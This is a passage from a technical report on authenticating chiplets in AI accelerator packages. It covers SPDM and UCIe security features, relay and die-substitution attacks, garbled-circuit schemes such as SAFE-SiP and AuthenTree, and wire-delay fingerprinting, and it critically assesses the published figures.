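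| Feature | What the standard fixes | What the vendor chooses |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM certificates | The maker's chain goes in slot 0 if the device uses certificates | Whether to use certificates, and whether slot 0 can change |
| SPDM challenge | Both sides contribute a random number | Whether the device answers challenges |
| SPDM measurements | The messages for requesting and returning them | What to measure, and whether to sign it |
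| SPDM protected sessions | Encrypted messages must also carry an authentication code | Whether to support sessions, and whether both sides authenticate |
| UCIe 2.0 management | Some core functions, if the package adopts the layer | Whether to adopt it, and whether to use hardware or firmware |
| UCIe 3.0 additions | Common methods for firmware loading, urgent messages and shutdown | Many of the management features |

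A chiplet that complies with UCIe may not be able to prove its identity. A designer who needs this proof should specify in the purchase contract which SPDM commands the chiplet must support, and who will certify its key and when.

### One main security chiplet

A 2026 Semiconductor Engineering article promoting Rambus's products proposes a more definite version of the consortium's earlier outline. In this design, a main security chiplet decides which other chiplets to accept. It checks their certificates against lists of approved and revoked identities, rejects outdated firmware, and controls who can use the debugging features. Each other chiplet has a lighter root of trust that protects its key, checks its boot code, and sets up encrypted sessions.

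This division makes sense because if every vendor's chiplet followed its own rules, an attacker could look for the most permissive one, and if only the main chiplet had any security, compromising one of its neighbours might be enough. Rambus sells circuits for both roles, the RT-6xx family for the main chiplet and the RT-1xx family for the others, so it benefits if every chiplet needs one. The article doesn't give their size, power or price.

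The article's standard for a chiplet's identity is also too loose. It treats a key as giving the chiplet a real, hardware-backed identity whether the chiplet derives the key from a PUF, generates it with a random number generator, or imports it from outside. A substitute mounted by the packaging house could meet that standard too, unless the designer accepts only keys certified before packaging.

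The main security chiplet could be a separate die or one of the compute dies, such as a GPU die in a package like the B200. If it is separate, the compute dies need the bypass protection described earlier.

### iTrustlet

A full signing circuit may be too large for the simplest chiplets. A research group led from the University of Lübeck has designed a smaller alternative called iTrustlet, described in the peer-reviewed journal article *Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic and colleagues, 2025). iTrustlet combines a PUF with authenticated encryption, which hides a message and reveals any change to it. A conventional root of trust runs an integration protocol with the iTrustlet on each chiplet to verify that nobody has altered or replaced the chiplet.

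The chipmaker NXP built a related version. NXP's *VE-Jupiter* (2024), a report on the German government-funded project behind the design, describes a PUF made from ring oscillators, loops of logic gates that run at slightly different speeds on every chip. This version uses a keyed hash instead of authenticated encryption. In general, a check of this kind has the form

t = HMAC(K, N)

where N is the challenge and K is a secret that both sides know. NXP's protocol has two stages:

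1. In a binding step, a secure element, which is a small hardened security chip, establishes a protected relationship with the iTrustlet.
2. The iTrustlet stands between a protected circuit and the rest of the chip, and allows access to the circuit only after the authenticity checks succeed.

This second stage is very useful against a bypass, because the protected circuit stays unavailable if the secure element is missing. Wiring around the iTrustlet would defeat this protection, but the iTrustlet and the circuit it guards are on the same die, where the packaging house can't easily alter the connections.

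Ewert and colleagues report that their design added 0.49% to the area and 1.2% to the power of a custom chip. On an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip often used for prototypes, the figures were 1.24% and 1.84%. The same circuit adds a smaller percentage to a larger chip, so the figures would probably be much lower on a GPU die.

This lightweight design has a limitation that SPDM signatures don't have. With a keyed hash, anyone who can check an answer can also forge one, because both require K. A remote customer can't check the iTrustlet directly and has to rely on the root of trust to report the result correctly. Binding is another form of enrolment, so a packaging house that does it unsupervised could bind a substitute.

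NXP tested its version on an FPGA connected to one of its commercial secure elements. Engineers placed a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, between the two to simulate attacks on the connection. NXP says it validated the secure communication and tested the system against selected attacks. This is a reasonable test of whether someone can read or change messages, but a device in that position can also forward them unchanged.

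### A genuine die in the wrong place

A valid answer to a challenge shows that some die holds the private key, but not that this die is at the other end of the wire. An impostor could forward the security die's random number to a genuine die and send back the signature. The certificate, the random numbers and the signature would all be correct. The forged French payment cards worked the same way.

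SPDM does little to prevent relaying. DMTF notes, when discussing a different attack, that a device signs a reply to any correctly formed challenge. DMTF's threat assessment also leaves out the limitations of the physical connection. Authentication through a die's test port isn't necessarily better. *AuthenTree* (2025), which proposes one of the schemes that hide die signatures from the assembler, lists GATE-SiP, an earlier test-port method, as vulnerable to man-in-the-middle attacks.

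Encrypting the link removes most of what an impostor could gain. The impostor can forward gᵃ and gᵇ but can't compute K, so it can't read the messages or change them undetected, and the genuine die still has to do all the work. This holds only if the dies protect all the important traffic between them. If they authenticate at boot and then communicate without protection, the impostor can take over once authentication is finished.

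That is probably sufficient for the second GPU die in a B200, because its value is in the computing it does, and an attacker would gain little by relaying many terabytes per second to a genuine GPU die somewhere else. A small security die that only sends occasional approvals is a harder case, because one genuine security die could approve work for dozens of compute dies in other packages, even if every session is perfectly encrypted.

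The simplest defence is to make each security die open sessions only with the compute die listed with it in the package manifest, and each compute die only with that security die. An attacker would then need a genuine security die for every extra compute die, and relaying would no longer reduce the number needed.

A designer could also try to measure the distance between the dies. The time between sending a challenge and receiving the answer is

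t = 2d/v + p

where *d* is the distance, *v* is the speed of the signal and *p* is the time the other die takes to respond. Timing an ordinary signature doesn't work because *p* is too large and variable. SPDM lets each device declare how long its cryptography takes, and even ask for more time. A signal in a cable travels about 0.2 metres per nanosecond, so if the verifier allows just 10 microseconds more than the genuine die needs, that die could be a kilometre away.

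Distance-bounding protocols, which researchers have studied for contactless cards, avoid this by doing the slow cryptography beforehand. The two dies use their shared key and fresh random numbers to prepare two lists of secret bits. The security die then sends a series of random bits, and each bit determines which list the other die answers from. Looking up an answer takes almost no time, so *p* is small and predictable. An impostor too far from the genuine die to forward each bit in time could guess the bit and get the genuine die's answer in advance. Half its guesses would be right, and when one was wrong it would still have an even chance of answering correctly, so it would pass each round with probability 3/4. Its chance of passing 64 rounds is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million.

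Figures in Das Sharma's *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (2025) indicate what such timing could detect. UCIe's slow management connection, the sideband, runs at 800 megahertz, so one clock cycle lasts 1.25 nanoseconds. At half the speed of light, a signal could travel about 9 centimetres and back in that time. A check accurate to one cycle could therefore detect a genuine die in another server, but not reliably one elsewhere in the same package. The check would need a dedicated circuit because an urgent sideband message can take up to 60 nanoseconds to cross one link. A check that tolerated that much extra delay would miss a die 6 metres away.

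The layout of the management connections also affects security. Negi and Dixit describe routes that pass through several chiplets, each of which adds delay and could interfere. UCIe 3.0 extends the sideband's reach from 25 to 100 millimetres, so the director can connect directly to every chiplet in a star pattern, which Das Sharma says is better for security. A designer who adds a timing check should calculate the permitted delay from the drawings, because a limit measured on the finished package would include any delay from a hidden relay.

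None of this helps much if the packaging house mounts the impostor and the genuine die a few millimetres apart. A designer would then have to rely on encryption and on physical checks for the extra die.

### The cost for proprietary links and memory

NVIDIA could authenticate its dies without UCIe. DMTF allows other standards bodies to define ways of carrying SPDM over other connections, and vendors to add their own messages. One of the white paper's five editors was an NVIDIA engineer, so the company presumably knows the standard well. For a proprietary link, NVIDIA would mainly need key circuits on each die, a certificate authority and engineering work. But an outside assessor couldn't test the result without NVIDIA's help.

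A challenge at each boot uses hardly any computing power, but encrypting all the traffic afterwards could use a lot. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the H100 come to roughly 3.5% of its computing power for each terabyte per second. At that rate, encrypting the 10 terabytes per second between the dies of a Blackwell Ultra would take about 35% of an H100's computing power. The Blackwell Ultra is faster, so encryption would take a smaller share of its computing power, and dedicated encryption circuits might reduce that share further but would take up die area. Even so, few customers would want to give up that much computing power or die area for encryption.

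The dies could instead authenticate the data without encrypting it. An impostor could then read the data but not change it undetected. A 16-byte authentication code on every 256-byte block, for example, would add about 6% to the traffic, plus the work of computing the codes. Protecting only the control messages, where a forged approval would do the most harm, would add even less overhead. A connection at the sideband's speed carries 0.1 gigabytes per second, one hundred-thousandth of the traffic between the GPU dies.

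Memory is harder because someone would first have to put keys in it. HBM4's base die should have room for a circuit like iTrustlet, but the memory makers would have to either agree on a common method through JEDEC or build it into custom base dies. They would also have to certify each stack, which would take 208 million certificates in 2027 if all of the 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES expects that year had eight stacks each.

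Reading the certificate chains of eight stacks, one after another, would take less than a second, so boot time isn't an obstacle. SPDM limits a chain to 64 kibibytes. The longest possible chain would take about a tenth of a second to read at 5 megabits per second, which Das Sharma's slides list as the low end for a serial test port.

SPDM also has simpler options for devices that can't manage certificates, such as storing the device's public key in the component that will authenticate the device. DMTF cautions that software can't verify where such a key came from, so this step needs physical security. That rules out letting the packaging house store the keys unsupervised. SK hynix could instead send NVIDIA a signed list of the public keys in each shipment, and NVIDIA could include them in the package manifest.

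A key in the base die would identify the stack but wouldn't protect the data that the GPU sends to it. Protecting that data would still require the memory encryption discussed earlier.

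## Authenticating dies without trusting the company that assembles them

Certificates and challenges protect against a dishonest packaging house only if other parties enroll the dies and check their answers. Researchers have proposed several schemes for packages whose makers don't trust one another, and the later ones explicitly treat the packaging house as a possible adversary. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman described one of these in *SAFE-SiP* (2025) and followed it with *AuthenTree* later that year.

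Both schemes use multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. The inputs here are a die's signature and the reference it should match. In this literature, a "signature" is an identifying string of bits that a circuit on the die produces, unlike the digital signatures in earlier sections. The "integrator" is the company that designs the package and buys its dies, which for a B200 would be NVIDIA.

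### Earlier schemes with a central checker

Earlier work was largely about protecting tests. After assembly, a tester sends each die patterns of bits and compares the responses with those of a working die. The patterns can reveal details of a die's design, and they may pass through other companies' dies to reach it. *GATE-SiP* (2024) deals with a malicious die that blocks, alters or copies the patterns. Its protocol authenticates a die through the test port before sending it sensitive patterns, and encrypts only part of the data to save time. In simulation, the protocol had an area overhead of 6.74% and a timing overhead of 14.31%. It would do little against a packaging house that ran the tester itself.

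Test equipment reads a die's internal state through a scan chain, a long string of the die's own memory cells. According to Tashdid and colleagues, SECT-HI encrypts the output of the scan chains and embeds watermarks, so that only verified packages go into use. If the designer held the decryption key, a contractor could run the test but not read the results, and would find it hard to fake a pass. The contractor could still test a genuine package and ship an altered one, unless the encrypted results identified the individual package. *SAFET-HI* (Haidar, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) continued this work on encrypted testing.

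SECT-HI is also large and slow, with an area of 5.11 square millimetres and a delay of 280 milliseconds according to *AuthenTree*. The area is large for a small chiplet but only about 0.6% of a GPU die near the reticle limit, and the delay matters little when a data-centre GPU boots.

*PQC-HI* (Ul Islam Sami, Zamiri Azar and colleagues, 2024) uses post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers, to authenticate chiplets and establish shared keys. The scheme is meant to stop people from probing the package or extracting data through an active interposer. On an FPGA, it needs 76,999 lookup tables (the chip's basic logic blocks) when it uses Kyber for key agreement and Dilithium for digital signatures, but only 1,842 with Kyber alone. Signing therefore accounts for nearly all of the lookup tables.

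All three schemes rely on a trusted chiplet or security module, according to *AuthenTree*. Tech Design Forum's *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* describes one such design by Mark Tehranipoor, who co-wrote PQC-HI. A central security module queries every chiplet, and the chiplets activate only if they can verify their environment. Each chiplet also has an "odometer" that records whether it has run before and for how long, which would be a good way to expose a die from a discarded product. Tehranipoor puts the module in an FPGA. If the designer loaded the FPGA's circuits after getting the package back, the packaging house would mount an unprogrammed FPGA and have less opportunity to tamper with the module's logic.

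### How a garbled circuit compares two numbers

A central checker that knows all the dies' signatures can leak or copy them. Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s, let two parties compare secrets without showing them to each other. Snyder explains that the method can convert any function into a secure one by treating the function as a circuit of logic gates and masking each gate's inputs and outputs.

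Suppose a die has the two-bit signature 10 and a checker has the reference 10. They want to know whether the two are equal. The circuit needs three gates:

c = (a₁ = b₁), d = (a₂ = b₂), e = c ∧ d

where a₁ and a₂ are the bits of the die's signature, and b₁ and b₂ are the bits of the reference. The gate for c outputs 1 if the first bits match.

The checker first generates two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, each typically 128 bits long. At the first gate, the labels are A₀ and A₁ for the die's bit, B₀ and B₁ for the reference bit, and C₀ and C₁ for the output. The checker then encrypts the correct output label under each pair of input labels, one A and one B.

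| Die's bit | Reference bit | Equal? | What the checker encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | C₁, under A₀ and B₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | C₀, under A₀ and B₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C₀, under A₁ and B₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | C₁, under A₁ and B₁ |

The checker makes similar tables for the other two gates, and the comparison proceeds as follows.

1. The checker shuffles the rows of each table and sends the die only the encrypted column.
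2. It also sends the labels for its own bits. Its first bit is 1, so it sends B₁. To the die, this is just a random string.
3. The die needs the label for its own first bit, A₁, but doesn't want to tell the checker what the bit is. A procedure called oblivious transfer solves this. The checker offers both A₀ and A₁, the die can open only one, and the checker doesn't find out which.
4. With A₁ and B₁, the die can decrypt exactly one row of the first table. It gets C₁, but can't tell whether that label means 0 or 1.
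5. The die does the same for the second bits and gets D₁. It uses C₁ and D₁ to open one row of the last table, and gets E₁.
6. The die returns E₁. The checker knows that E₁ means "equal" and accepts the die.

If the die's signature had been 11, the last step would have produced E₀, and the checker would have learned that the numbers differed but not which bit was wrong. A fake die with the wrong signature can't just send E₁, because it never sees that label and has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing it.

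In this simple version, a match reveals the die's signature to the checker, because the checker already has the reference. To keep the signature secret, the reference has to be something like a hash of the signature, and the garbled circuit has to compute the hash before comparing. That takes many thousands of gates instead of three. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) estimates that a check of this kind needs 0.6 to 1 megabyte of data per die and takes 5 to 30 microseconds over a fast link inside the package. Sending that data over a test port at 5 megabits per second would take 1 to 1.6 seconds.

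The basic protocol also assumes that both sides are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the rules but may try to learn secrets from the messages. A dishonest checker could garble a different circuit, such as one that outputs the first bit of the signature, and the die wouldn't detect the change. If the die did the garbling, a fake die could send a circuit that always outputs "equal". Stronger protocols prevent both attacks but require more computation and communication. Defending against a packaging house would require one of these, since a company willing to swap a die is unlikely to follow the protocol.

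### SAFE-SiP

Tashdid and colleagues consider three scenarios, all of which assume that the company that makes the interposer and assembles the package is untrusted. In the first, the die vendors are also untrusted and might probe each other's dies. In the second, the integrator might try to extract the vendors' signatures so that it can reuse or overproduce their dies. In the third, only the packaging company is dishonest, and it might add hidden circuits or build extra packages. A dishonest packaging company is much closer to the concern about AI accelerators than the rogue neighbouring die in GATE-SiP.

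Each vendor builds circuits into its die that produce a signature, garble it, and compute a SHA-256 hash. The vendor gives the integrator a reference in advance. The packaging house assembles the dies and sends the package to the integrator, which starts it and triggers the check through the standard test circuits. A die that the integrator made itself, and therefore trusts, compares the results with the references. If they match, the package stores hashes of the results in memory that can be written only once. At every later boot, it repeats the check against those hashes and disables any die that fails.

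The garbling circuit replaces each bit of the signature with a random label:

0 → r₀ ‖ L₀, 1 → r₁ ‖ L₁

where L₀ and L₁ are random strings from a generator on the die, and r₁ is the complement of r₀. A signature of W bits becomes W × κ bits, where κ is a security parameter. A 64-bit signature with κ = 64 therefore comes out as 4,096 bits. The hash circuit then condenses the results from all the dies, four in the example:

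H = Hash(G(S₁), G(S₂), G(S₃), G(S₄))

where G(S₁) is the garbled signature of die 1. The integrator's die works with labels and hashes, so it can check a signature without ever reading it.

The paper leaves out much of how this works. A garbled circuit needs more than labels, and Tashdid and colleagues don't describe the encrypted gate tables or the oblivious transfer. More seriously, they say that the labels are fresh and random each time, to prevent an attacker from replaying an old answer. But then G(S₁) and its hash would change at every boot, so a genuine die would fail the comparison with the stored value. If the labels stay the same so that the hashes match, an attacker can record a good answer and replay it. A working version would need to prevent replay while still letting the checker verify the answer, such as by including a fresh challenge in a computation that the checker can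 repeat.

The paper's main security figure is the 2¹⁹² complexity of a brute-force attack, which multiplies 2⁶⁴ guesses for the random labels by 2¹²⁸ for the hash. A packaging house would more likely replay or relay a genuine answer, or replace the die that checks it, and none of these attacks requires guessing.

Tashdid and colleagues also acknowledge that authentication won't detect a hidden circuit if the foundry adds it without disturbing the signature or the garbling. Only separate tests after manufacture might detect it.

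The evidence for SAFE-SiP comes from synthesis, in which software turns a design into a list of gates and estimates its area, power and speed, and not from a manufactured chip. The researchers added the circuits to five open-source designs using a 14-nanometre library. Four are general-purpose processors (Ariane, CVA6, OR1200 and one called RISC-V), and the fifth is NVDLA, a small AI accelerator released by NVIDIA. At the higher security setting, the circuits increased area by 1.84% to 7.92% and power by 2.37% to 34.08%.

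The check takes 192 clock cycles. That is about 0.2 microseconds at the 1 gigahertz clock the paper mentions, but 1.9 microseconds at 100 megahertz, the speed for which the design was synthesised. The design's slowest path takes 8.5 nanoseconds, too long for a much faster clock. The difference hardly matters for a check at boot, but it suggests that the design needs more work before anyone relies on its figures.

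### AuthenTree

In SAFE-SiP, one die makes the final decision, so anyone who compromises it can get every other die accepted. *AuthenTree* spreads the decision over several of the integrator's dies. Its threat model is also broader and includes vendors supplying counterfeits, the packaging house replacing dies or building extra packages, the integrator copying signatures, and the compromise of any single checking die.

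The dies form a tree with the integrator's dies at the top. These authenticate one another and agree on a trusted group, which then checks the vendors' dies below. When a die fails, a different set of checkers tests it again, over different wires where possible. The package rejects a die that fails by every route, but if it fails by only one, the fault is probably in the wiring.

Each checking die holds only a share of a secret signature, and a certain number of dies must cooperate to authenticate anything. The paper doesn't specify how to divide the secret, but a standard method uses points on a line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. Three dies receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find that it crosses the y-axis at 7, while one point alone is consistent with any secret. An attacker who compromised one checker would therefore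 learn nothing about the secret and couldn't approve a fake die with that checker alone.

It isn't clear that the tested design works like the threshold scheme above, which can authenticate without the third die. When the researchers removed one die's share to simulate a denial of service, the final hash changed and authentication failed. They present this as a strength because the interference is easy to notice, but it also means that a single faulty or hostile checker could stop the whole package from authenticating.

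AuthenTree also drops the garbling, on the grounds that hashing alone is enough. Each die hashes its signature together with a fresh random number, so an old answer can't be reused. But checking the answer means computing the same hash, which requires the signature. The checkers must either combine their shares, which reveals the whole signature to one of them, or compute the hash jointly without combining the shares. Joint computation is the slow and computationally intensive part of multi-party computation. The reported latency of 96 cycles at 1 gigahertz, or about 0.1 microseconds, is the time one SHA-256 circuit takes to produce one hash, and it doesn't seem to include the joint computation.

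The researchers synthesised AuthenTree with the same kind of 14-nanometre library and used FPGA tools for prototyping, but again made no chips. The five designs are the same as before.

| Test design | Extra area, SAFE-SiP (κ = 64) | Extra area, AuthenTree | Extra power, SAFE-SiP (κ = 64) | Extra power, AuthenTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | 7.92% | 2.02% | 34.08% | 1.83% |
| NVDLA | 5.05% | 1.33% | 2.37% | 0.13% |
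| RISC-V | 2.09% | 0.54% | 7.43% | 0.43% |
| Ariane | 1.91% | 0.49% | 4.67% | 0.26% |
| OR1200 | 1.84% | 0.48% | 4.12% | 0.23% |

The often-quoted 0.48% area overhead is the lowest of the five results. The added circuit takes up about 0.007 square millimetres in each case, so the percentage mostly reflects the size of the design around it. On an 800-square-millimetre GPU die, the circuit would take up about 0.001% of the area. Even SAFE-SiP's 0.1 square millimetres would be negligible, so area isn't a reason to reject either scheme for an accelerator.

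*AuthenTree* also claims to be nearly 14 times smaller than SAFE-SiP, but the percentages in the table suggest a factor of about four. The figures differ because the SAFE-SiP paper lists each of the five designs as 3.7 times larger than *AuthenTree* does, although both list exactly the same baseline power. The two papers probably measured area differently, in which case four is the fairer comparison.

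Neither paper tests the attacks that matter most here. The researchers simulated tampering by flipping bits in the signature or disturbing the garbling, then measured how much the output changed. About half the output bits changed, as expected with any good hash function. These results provide little evidence about substitution, because a dishonest assembler wouldn't corrupt a signature by accident.

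### Who enrols the dies and who runs the check

The table compares what each scheme guards against with what a dishonest packaging house might still control.

| Scheme | Suspected attackers | What it has to trust | What a packaging house might control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE-SiP | Another die in the package, during testing | A central security chiplet or module | The tester |
| SECT-HI | Counterfeiters and people who read test data | The same | The choice of package to test |
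| PQC-HI | People who probe the package or extract data through the interposer | The same | The mounting of the trusted part |
| SAFE-SiP | The packaging house, plus the vendors or the integrator in some scenarios | The integrator's own die, and the vendors' references | The mounting of the checking die, and perhaps the first boot |
| AuthenTree | Any company in the supply chain, plus individual checking dies | Enough honest checking dies, and whoever loads their secrets | The mounting of every checking die, and perhaps the loading |

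SAFE-SiP handles enrolment better. The vendor supplies the reference before the packaging house receives the die, so a substitute from elsewhere should fail. But the signatures come from watermark circuits, which usually mark a design rather than a single copy. If every copy of a die gives the same signature, a reject from the scrap bin will pass. A foundry that also does the packaging, like TSMC, would have the layout of the watermark circuit and might be able to reproduce it. A PUF would avoid both problems.

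The integrator also runs the check itself, after the package comes back. Under a turnkey arrangement, however, the first boot would happen on the contractor's equipment, and the contractor could write hashes for an altered package into the permanent memory. To prevent this, NVIDIA would have to run the first check remotely or have the packages sent back.

SAFE-SiP also does not explain how the integrator knows that the checking die is genuine. The packaging house mounts that die too, and could replace it with one that accepts everything. The integrator would have to authenticate the checking die from outside the package, most simply with a certificate from wafer test, and could then authenticate the other logic dies in the same way.

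AuthenTree makes it harder to swap a die by requiring several checkers, but one packaging house handles all of them. If it replaced the whole group, the fakes would pass one another's checks. Replacing the group would be expensive if the checkers were large compute dies, and the attack would fail if an outside verifier also required a certificate from one of them. Using several checkers helps much more when they come from companies unlikely to collude and each company enrols its own dies before assembly.

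Loading the shares is also difficult, because every package contains a different set of dies and each checker needs shares of its own neighbours' signatures. The integrator could choose the sets at wafer test, but then a bad solder joint or a last-minute change of die would mean the shares no longer matched the package. It is more convenient to load them after assembly, but the package may still be on the packaging house's tester at that point. *AuthenTree* states that each die has a unique signature but does not specify who records it or where. *InterPUF* assumes that enrolment happens in a trusted environment, but runs it on an outside contractor's test equipment, with a security module to sign the records.

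For a B200, the tree would also be very small, because the package has only two GPU dies to act as checkers and its memory stacks have no secret signatures to check. The stacks' wiring is fixed, so it would be hard to retest a stack by another route.

A packaging house could also skip the check by leaving out or disconnecting the checker. Both schemes are supposed to disable a die that fails the check, but they depend on compute dies that won't run without approval, just as a separate security die does.

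### Whether the dies' makers have anything to hide

Multi-party computation is worth the extra computation when the parties have secrets to keep from each other. In SAFE-SiP's setting they do, because an integrator that learned a vendor's signature could put it on copies of the vendor's die. But NVIDIA designs both of the B200's GPU dies, so it can hold both reference signatures, and hiding one die's signature from the other die's designer would achieve nothing.

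The B200's memory comes from another company, SK hynix, which might not want NVIDIA or the packaging house to be able to imitate its stacks. Certified keys in the base dies would already prevent this, because NVIDIA would hold only the public halves. A remote customer could also check a stack's response, whereas in SAFE-SiP or AuthenTree the result comes from dies inside the package, and the customer has to trust those dies. For today's accelerators, ordinary certificates look like the better choice. The academic schemes would make more sense for very small chiplets that have a PUF and a hash circuit but no room for public-key signatures, or if accelerators began to combine compute dies from rival vendors.

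Searching for duplicate memory serial numbers may mean comparing the records of rival accelerator designers, and neither will want to show the other how many accelerators it has built. Exchanging hashed serial numbers wouldn't keep them secret, because a GPU could hash every possible 34-bit number in under a minute. Multi-party computation can find the entries that two private lists have in common without revealing the rest, and it could run on ordinary servers that the packaging house never touches. Rival governments could use the same method to compare registers of AI chips.

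## Detecting changes by measuring wire delays and power impedance

A hidden relay or an extra die can pass every check described so far by forwarding messages unchanged or by never responding. But it still adds load to a wire or connects more transistors to the power supply, and a trusted die nearby may be able to measure the difference. The trusted die can time the signals that arrive from its neighbours, or disturb the shared power supply and record how the voltage responds.

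Neither measurement requires the neighbouring part to have a key, which makes both attractive for memory stacks and wiring. However, both normally compare a new reading with an old one, so they are much better at showing that a package has changed than that it was right in the first place.

### Timing a wire from one end

In *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb (2022) show how one die can fingerprint its connection to another. They trust only the receiving die. The other die only has to send a prearranged pattern.

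The method reuses a circuit that fast links already have. A receiver reads each wire at regular clock ticks, and it can shift those ticks slightly so that it reads every bit in the middle. Deric and Holcomb deliberately shift them away from the middle. If the receiver reads a wire too soon after the sender switches it from 0 to 1, the change hasn't arrived yet and it still reads 0, but if it waits long enough, it reads 1. They define the wire's delay as the wait at which 0 and 1 are equally likely.

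In an example from Deric and Holcomb's conference slides, the share of misread signals fell from 100% to 87%, 48%, 12% and 0% as the receiver waited a little longer at each step. The point where half the signals were misread, very close to the 48% reading, gave a delay of 668 picoseconds. The clock moved in steps of about 14 picoseconds, but estimating between steps gives a much finer result. Repeated measurements of the same wire differed by about half a picosecond.

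A single wire's delay is still a poor fingerprint, because it rises with temperature and includes any error in the clock. Deric and Holcomb therefore compare wires in pairs:

D = (d₁ − c) − (d₂ − c) = d₁ − d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the delays of two neighbouring wires and c is the timing of the clock they share. The clock cancels out, and so does most of the effect of heat, which slows both wires. The remaining difference comes from manufacturing variation, so this is a PUF like those described earlier, except that it extends across two dies and the interposer.

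### Twenty FPGAs in Amazon's cloud

Deric and Holcomb tested the idea on an FPGA from Xilinx, now part of AMD, that has three dies side by side on a passive silicon interposer. At each boundary, 17,280 wires cross from one die to the next. They used 288 of these wires, in 144 pairs. They rented 20 such FPGAs through Amazon's cloud service and measured each one 100 times.

To compare two readings, they added up the differences over all the pairs:

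Δ = |D₁ − D₁′| + |D₂ − D₂′| + … + |D₁₄₄ − D₁₄₄′|

Δ averaged 68.3 picoseconds across 10,000 random comparisons between readings from the same device, and 847.7 picoseconds across another 10,000 comparisons between different devices. The two groups didn't overlap, since the largest value for the same device was 124.0 picoseconds and the smallest for different devices was 686.1.

Pairing the wires didn't fully cancel the effect of heat. Deric and Holcomb filled each die with 38,400 power-wasting circuits and warmed the device by about 25 °C. The average wire slowed by 24.6 picoseconds, but some wires were twice as sensitive to temperature as others. When the two readings came from very different temperatures, the same device began to look like a different one. To fix this, they gave each wire a correction factor based on how its delay changes when the average delay of all the wires changes.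 With the correction, even the widest temperature gaps made the results only slightly worse. An accelerator's temperature changes a lot between idling and full load, so a designer would probably have to measure each wire at several temperatures during enrolment.

The evidence on ageing is more limited. To test for it, the researchers held half the wires at 0 and half at 1 between measurements, and the two groups did not drift apart. But the experiment lasted about three hours, half of it at 50 °C, whereas a data-centre GPU runs for years.

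### Choosing a threshold

A device needs a rule for deciding whether a new reading matches the enrolled one. Deric and Holcomb suggest a threshold of 150.31 picoseconds. The die accepts its neighbour if Δ is below the threshold and rejects it if Δ is above. Any threshold between 124.0 and 686.1 picoseconds would have classified all their data correctly.

They arrived at 150.31 by fitting a bell curve to each group of comparisons. The curve for the same device has a mean of 68.1 and a standard deviation of 9.8, and the curve for different devices has a mean of 848.5 and a standard deviation of 68.6. The distances from the threshold to the two means are

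(150.31 − 68.1) / 9.8 ≈ 8.4 standard deviations

(848.5 − 150.31) / 68.6 ≈ 10.2 standard deviations

The researchers calculate from the fitted curves that the chances of a false alarm and of accepting the wrong device are both 2.259 × 10⁻²⁴.

No experiment could confirm an error rate as low as 10⁻²⁴, and this one had only 20 devices. Twenty devices form 190 pairs, so the 10,000 comparisons between devices are repeated measurements of the same 190 cases. If 190 independent cases produce no errors, the usual statistical rule lets us conclude only that the true error rate is probably below 3/190, or about 1.6%. The 10⁻²⁴ figure depends on assuming that the bell curve keeps its shape ten standard deviations from the middle, where there are no data.

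The printed figures are also slightly inconsistent. A threshold 8.4 standard deviations above the mean implies a false-alarm rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, ten million times the stated rate. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because cracked solder joints would cause false alarms far more often than either rate implies, but it shows that such figures mean little. The wide gap between 124.0 and 686.1 is much better evidence, and it is encouraging.

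### Swapped dies and tapped wires

Deric and Holcomb compared separate FPGAs rather than swapping a die in one. Separate FPGAs differ in both dies, the interposer and every joint, but a real swap might change only the sending die and its joints. The fingerprint would then change by less than 847.7 picoseconds.

Their other experiments help to estimate how much less. When they timed signals switching from 1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the wires were the same but different transistors drove them, and the new fingerprint had almost nothing in common with the old one (a correlation of 0.054). Reversing the direction of the signals gave 0.045. Most of the fingerprint therefore comes from the transistors at the ends of the wires. If the sending and receiving ends contribute equally, replacing only the sending die would produce a Δ of about

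848 × √½ ≈ 600 picoseconds

which is still four times the threshold. The method should be good at detecting a swapped die.

This method may be worse at detecting a swapped interposer. A correlation of about 0.05 suggests that the wires account for around 5% of the variation. Replacing the interposer with another of the same design, while keeping both dies, would then produce a difference of roughly 190 picoseconds (848 × √0.05). That is too close to the threshold to be reliable, because the 5% is so uncertain. An interposer with longer or rerouted wires would be easier to detect.

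Deric and Holcomb didn't test probing either. They estimated that a fine probe touching a wire would add about 4% to its capacitance and therefore about 4%, or 27 picoseconds, to its delay. That change would be obvious in a single pair, which normally varies by half a picosecond. But Δ adds up all 144 pairs, so one tapped wire would raise a typical reading only from 68 to 95, and the device would still pass. By this estimate, an attacker could tap three wires in different pairs and stay just under the limit of 150.31. Deric and Holcomb acknowledge that detecting probing may need a rule more sensitive to changes in a few wires. One simple rule would be to set a limit for each pair.

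Even with that rule, an attacker who tapped both wires of a pair equally would leave the difference between their delays unchanged, so the designer should also check individual delays. The experiment measured 288 wires, less than 2% of those available, and would not measure a tap on any of the others. In an accelerator, the slow control lines are the easiest to tamper with, but may lack adjustable receivers that could time them.

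Some probing barely affects a wire's delay. A follow-up study by Deric, Mitard and colleagues, *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, used a laser to read signals from the same model of FPGA without touching the wires. According to the abstract, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *probing attacks against chiplets*, the laser changed a wire's delay by only 0.792 picoseconds, even at full power. Deric's dissertation, *Evaluation of Defense and Attack Strategies for Chiplet-Based Systems* (2025), concludes that delay sensors don't protect adequately against this, because noise and local heating obscure the change. It proposes masking the data instead. Laser probing needs a specialised microscope, so it is more of a concern if a GPU ends up in a hostile laboratory than during assembly.

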